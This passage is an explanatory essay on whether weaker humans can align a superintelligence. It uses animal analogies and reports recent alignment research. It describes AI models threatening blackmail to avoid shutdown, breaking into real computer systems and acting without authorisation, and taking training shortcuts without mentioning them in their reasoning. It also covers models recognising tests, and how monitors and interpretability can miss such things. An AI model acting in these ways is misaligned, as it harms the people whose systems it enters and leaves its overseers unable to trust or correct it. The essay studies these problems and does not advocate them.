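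Most of what a superintelligence might do would be harder to check than that. Suppose one advised a city to close its port and build another 40 kilometres up the coast, for reasons involving trade, silt and the next 30 years of shipping. The city would have no checker to verify this advice, and couldn't try both choices and compare. Officials could read the machine's reasons and might understand all of them. But as Tao points out, generative AI is trained to produce answers that look satisfactory, and in a field without a checker it is hard to tell whether they are. By the time shipping figures showed whether the advice was right, the city would probably have built flats on the site of the old port.

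## What changes when the weaker party builds the stronger one

People have ways to shape and check an AI that no animal has had with people. As Russell points out, the ancestors of gorillas produced the human lineage by accident, whereas AI developers choose what a model reads, which of its answers to reward and when to release it. They can also test it thousands of times, examine the numbers inside it and ask it questions in plain English. A city that distrusted a model's advice about its port could raise the matter with the company that made the model.

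But people can build something without deciding exactly how it turns out. Developers set up a training process that adjusts a modern AI model's billions of numbers until it scores well, rather than writing the model line by line. This is closer to breeding than to engineering. Breeders who selected chickens for fast growth got it, but they also unintentionally produced many birds with legs too weak for their weight.

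Alignment means making an AI's aims and conduct fit what people want. It could fail because the machine doesn't follow instructions, or because people have no sensible instructions to give. Most research is about getting the machine to comply, but the lack of sensible instructions is worth considering first, because it would remain a problem even if the training worked perfectly.

### Humans in the service of ants

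A superintelligence would probably have options that no person has ever thought of. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks how people could give useful instructions about such options. No person can give an example of one, so he imagines that ants have aligned humans with the ants' interests, and writes short memoirs by seven of these humans. He sets aside how the ants could have done this. The humans count as aligned only if they do what ants would want in the ants' own terms, so looking after ants well by human standards is not enough.

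The first human builds bridges for his colony and spears anteaters, and finds the work deeply satisfying. When the ants start dying of a disease, he has no idea what to do, because humans have never studied anything beyond their tasks. An AI that only did jobs people already understood might be just as unhelpful in a new kind of crisis.

In the second memoir, anteater farms cover much of the land. Humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, so they breed anteaters, drop them beside the ants and spear them, sometimes too late to protect the ants. Researchers know this danger from AI, where a system trying to maximise a score may raise it without doing what the score was meant to measure. Conitzer adds that in most stories of this kind, people could have seen the trouble coming. The ants could not have foreseen the anteater farms, and nobody could explain the farms to them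 afterwards.

Conitzer imagines three ways the ants might prevent the farms by restricting what humans do. In the third memoir, humans may study the world in their spare time, but their work for the ants stays much the same. An AI could be limited in this way if it were trained to copy demonstrations, or forbidden to act on theories that people can't understand. The humans identify the fungus that is killing the ants, but the colonies collapse, which leaves the humans more time to study. In the fourth, humans may only provide information, like an AI that answers questions but never acts. They can tell the ants where food and predators are, but they can't explain infection. In the fifth, humans may act on what they know, but only in ways the ants would recognise. They can steer an infected ant away from the colony but can't develop an antifungal drug, and the fungus still spreads.

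The sixth memoir gives humans much more freedom. They may do anything except alter the anthill and a few other things that ants hold sacred. To protect the ants, which don't know what a planet is, they cover Mars with laboratories, expand through the galaxy and work on moving the Earth to safety as the sun changes. People might likewise put what they care about most off limits and leave an AI free to do the rest. Some would be happy with that. But this arrangement prevents the ants from living on other planets in slightly different anthills, which they might have liked. It may also be hard to say what the sacred things are. Conitzer mentions that people may care about what happens to ghosts, a concern that would be hard to handle for an AI that knew ghosts didn't exist.

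The last human is a spaceship engineer. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has tried to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After some controversy, it decided that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light so they could watch other colonies develop quickly. Some researchers propose something similar for AI, which would start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because an ant that could understand relativity would be a very different creature. If the Council gave up and maximised the ants' pleasure instead, it would be acting on its own view of what is good for them.

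Of these arrangements, only the anteater farms clearly leave the ants worse off than if there had been no humans. The fungus would presumably have come anyway, so ants that restrict their humans miss a cure but keep everything they had before. Conitzer allows that people might settle for a similar arrangement, as long as they admit what they are giving up.

### A weaker kind of AI

Many talented researchers work on these approaches, which is odd if the approaches fall so far short. Conitzer suspects that many of these researchers have a weaker kind of AI in mind, perhaps without realising it. They may expect AI to become only somewhat smarter than people, so that a person could still master any one topic after years of study. They may be worried about a machine that is vastly better at a few dangerous things, such as designing organisms, or one that only imitates people, but very fast and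 on a huge scale. Others may want to control an AI that isn't superintelligent but could build one that is. Or they may picture a machine that outthinks everybody without any understanding of what being a person feels like.

Conitzer doubts that AI will stop just above the human level, given how recently humans appeared. He finds a machine with a few dangerous abilities more realistic, and thinks current research could help with such a machine. Researchers also naturally choose problems they can run experiments on today.

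Conitzer thinks that with a true superintelligence, people would have to face some of the hardest questions in philosophy, such as whether there are moral facts. If there are, the machine might be better than people at discovering them, and people could worry less about what instructions to give it. But they might not like what it discovered. His example is that the right thing to do might be to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a society of lizards.

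### What an AI could explain

Much of what goes wrong for the ants happens because nobody can explain an infection to them. Ants have no language that could describe a fungus and, as far as anyone knows, no abstract ideas with which to understand the description. People have both, and they can often make a sensible decision about a treatment without knowing how it works. During Boston's smallpox epidemic of 1721, the doctor Zabdiel Boylston infected healthy people with matter from smallpox sores, which usually gave them a milder case. Nobody knew what a virus was, but people could see the advantage by comparing death rates, which were about 2% among his patients and about 14% among Bostonians who caught smallpox in the ordinary way.

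People would therefore lose less than ants under the restrictions in the middle memoirs. An AI that could only answer questions could tell people how to make the drug, and they could then make it. An AI that could take only actions people recognised could describe the drug's likely effects, test it on a few volunteers and then ask permission to continue.

Conitzer could reply that an AI whose proposals people can follow is not the kind he means. His argument then depends on whether there are important options that nobody could explain to people, even by describing the results. His chapter can't show that there are, for the reason he gives at the start. He offers quantum physics as a sign of human limits, because a century of work has not made it intuitive. But physicists who can't picture it have used it to design lasers and transistors, and patients who don't understand it can still decide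 whether to have an MRI scan.

A more practical difficulty is that the machine would choose how to word its explanations. In a 1982 experiment by Barbara McNeil and colleagues, doctors chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Of those told that 90% of patients survived the first month after surgery, 84% chose it, compared with only half of those told that 10% died in the first month. Both descriptions were true, and a machine that knew people well could steer many of their decisions in this way without lying. Being able to understand an explanation therefore protects people only if they can also get one from somebody else.

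### Letting the hen choose

People already do a modest version of the Council's work. Because animal-welfare scientists can't ask a hen what she wants, they give her a choice and see what she does. In 1965 a British government committee recommended a heavier mesh instead of fine hexagonal wire for the floors of hens' cages. When Barry Hughes and Arthur Black later let hens choose, the hens preferred the fine wire. The committee had meant well but guessed wrong about what is comfortable for a hen's foot.

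A choice shows which of two things an animal prefers but not how strongly, so researchers also make animals work for what they want. In a 2001 study, Georgia Mason and colleagues set up weighted doors that farmed mink had to push open to reach extras such as toys, a raised platform and a pool of water. As the researchers made the doors heavier, the mink worked hardest for the pool. When the researchers locked the mink out of the pool for a day, their level of a stress hormone rose about as much as when they went without food.

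These tests let a weaker party influence a stronger one without a shared language. But an animal can choose only among the options a researcher has thought of and built. Its choice also depends on what it is used to. Marian Dawkins found that hens from battery cages at first tended to choose a cage over an outdoor run, but came to prefer the run once they had spent some time in it. An animal also judges by what it can feel now. A cow that could choose would avoid the vaccination needle, because she can't learn from any arrangement of doors and pens that the vaccine prevents a disease.

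Researchers can't use a preference test to ask a mink whether there should be fur farms. People could tell an AI that they didn't like any of its options, or ask what each would lead to in 30 years. But if some options were beyond human concepts, people would be in roughly the same position as the mink. The AI could let them try an option and see whether they came back to it, but it would have to decide for itself which options to offer. The stronger party also has to act on the results, and many fur farms went on keeping mink without pools.

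### How far training carries

Conitzer assumes that people can get an AI to follow their instructions. The best evidence on this comes from experiments in which developers try to correct a specific fault. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put AI models from several companies into invented dilemmas. In one, a model read in a company's emails that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Models sometimes threatened to expose the affair.

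Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching Claude Why* how they trained this behaviour out of Claude. They first generated about 10,000 similar dilemmas and trained the model on responses in which an AI resisted the temptation. This reduced the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved from 22% to 15%. When the example responses also reasoned about why the tempting option was wrong, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more examples of this kind it fell to about 1%.

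A less direct method worked as well with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The researchers trained the model on conversations in which a person faced a dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. The model then behaved better in dilemmas of its own and did better on a broader check of its conduct. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Before training, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

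Comparative psychologists test animals in much the same way. A crow that has only learned a rule about holes fails when the experimenter changes the tube. Similarly, a model that has only learned how to behave in stories about blackmail may fail when the story changes. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on imitations of the test dilemmas, which made the test a worse guide to how the model would behave elsewhere. It hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than later models did in situations unlike its training.

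Good examples also don't fully determine what a model learns from them. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they were meant to behave, before the usual training on examples. Two models then trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which documents had been used earlier. Like a deer that steps back from a truck, a model that declines to blackmail an engineer may be doing so for any of several reasons.

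Jack Lindsey works on Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), he was less encouraging than Kutasov and colleagues had been seven months earlier. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues show that one kind of training can carry over a long way, from giving advice to acting alone, but that the obvious kind carries over badly. They ran most of their experiments on smaller or older models, and their main tests used dilemmas that anyone would recognise as ethical. Lindsey's remark covers much more than these tests do.

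Later events support his caution. By May 2026 Anthropic had applied the successful methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. That summer it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 on the live internet. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor security, motivated reasoning by the models, and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Evidently, a model can learn not to blackmail an engineer and still break into other people's computers.

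The successes are evidence too. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most current models seemed to him "pretty well aligned", although he was still very worried about future ones. Reducing a bad behaviour from 22% to 1% shows more influence than any gorilla has had over poachers. But people can't yet safely rely on that influence in situations nobody has thought to test.

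### What a model writes and what it does

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, so people can sometimes read about a bad plan before the model carries it out. This is useful only if the writing reflects what the model is doing, and developers can easily spoil that by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts (scoring well without doing the task properly), but accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, while the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

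The model need not have intended to hide anything. Daytime hunting can make a deer population more nocturnal without any deer planning it, and penalising what an overseer can see similarly favours whatever the overseer can't see. Google gives this as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning. But the written reasoning may become less informative even if every developer avoids such penalties. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

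People can also ask a model what it thinks, but its answer may depend on the wording. Kutasov and colleagues found that a model answered differently when asked what *Claude* thinks than when asked what *you* think, even if its training had included high-quality answers in line with the constitution. A model may therefore be able to describe the character it is supposed to have without having adopted it.

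Tests have a similar weakness. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on models that consider whether they are being tested. Such a model might behave just as well when it doesn't suspect a test, but researchers can't establish this with a test that makes it suspicious. Pfungst exposed Clever Hans simply by using questioners who didn't know the answers. It is much harder to design a test that a model won't recognize when it has read a great deal about tests.

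Mistaking a real situation for a test can be worse than the reverse. In the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed, the developers had told the models that their environment was a simulation, and the models discounted evidence that the systems around them were real. A model that treats most strange situations as tests may do real damage when one is not a test.

Researchers can sometimes learn what a model leaves out of its writing by examining its activations, the numbers it computes as it works. An elk has no comparable way to learn a hunter's plans, though it would benefit from one. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild them from the description alone. If the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, the description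 must have preserved much of the information in them. With this method, they found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 internally represented that it was being tested but did not say so.

The training rewards descriptions that help the second copy, which are not always the most truthful, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Because the descriptions are in human language, they could also miss distinctions that people have no concept for, the kind Pierucci and colleagues are looking for.

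Researchers are still far from a complete account of how a large model works. Lindsey's team used to work mostly towards one, but now prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team made a similar change in 2025. In terms of the five grades, developers can often predict what a model will do in familiar circumstances, but they understand only some of how it works.

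Someone also has to judge what all this evidence shows, and a company is not the best judge of its own product. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of their training or safeguards. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

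This is reassuring about the models of July 2026, but it gives very little reason to build a superintelligence, because limited capability is the one safeguard it would certainly lack.

### Where people are worse off than gorillas

Being the builder also has disadvantages, and some come from what people are building. A poacher who works out a better snare has to teach other poachers to make it, but copies of an AI model all start with the same skills and the same faults. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one task out of every 100,000. A developer who ran 10,000 tests would have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then gave the copies 100 million tasks a day, about 1,000 would go dangerously wrong. Copying also helps the developer, because one correction can reach every copy once somebody has noticed the fault.

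The speed of AI agents makes problems harder to notice. A supervisor who needs five minutes to check each action can check 96 in an eight-hour day, but a large team of agents could take that many actions in seconds. Developers can use other models to check the agents, but they then have to trust those models too, and a model that shares a fault with the agents could miss it.

People also have less time to get used to AI than animals have had to get used to people. Female elk take most of a decade to become very hard to shoot, and it helps that hunters with rifles behave much as they did when the elk's mothers were young. AI developers replace their models within months. Kutasov and colleagues published their results in May 2026, mainly from experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and by December Lindsey was writing about Mythos 5.2. What people learn about one model may still hold for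 its successor, but they have to check each time, and the successor may be better at recognising that it is being checked.

In principle, people could switch off an AI that turned out badly, whereas gorillas have no such power over people. Switching it off becomes harder as people come to depend on it, and domestic sheep are a better comparison for that dependence than gorillas. Wild sheep shed their coats, but people have bred merinos whose wool keeps growing, so a merino needs people to shear it even if it would rather avoid them. In 2021, rescuers in Australia found a stray merino, which they named Baarack, carrying about 35 kilograms of wool. People could become similarly dependent on machines, without being bred for it, if they let machines run their hospitals and power grids for so long that nobody remembered how to run them.

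AI safety work may go the same way. Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to train ten known faults, such as deception, out of a model. For comparison, 28 experienced human researchers each had up to eight hours to develop methods. The agents' best methods did better, and giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results. Eight hours is a short time for research, but the result is good news because more of this work can now get done.

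All ten faults had public benchmarks, so people could check for themselves whether the agents had succeeded. Other parts of alignment, such as detecting whether a model is hiding what it knows, have no such benchmark. If people hand that work to agents too, they will depend on the agents' judgment of whether a model is safe.

A single careful builder could take its time with all of this, but there are several builders, and each has reason to fear that the others will get ahead. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares of MIRI (posting as So8res, 2026) describes the excuse he hears from the leaders of AI companies. They acknowledge a sizable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity, but say they can't stop the race and can at least run it more safely than their competitors. He thinks anyone who accepts this has an even greater duty to try to change the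 circumstances.

The pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) writes in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. CA23 believes the company plans to get ahead, pause, and use its lead for alignment research, but CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. Anthropic took about six months to get from Claude Opus 4, in which its researchers found the blackmail problem, to Opus 4.5, which no longer blackmailed anyone in the tests.
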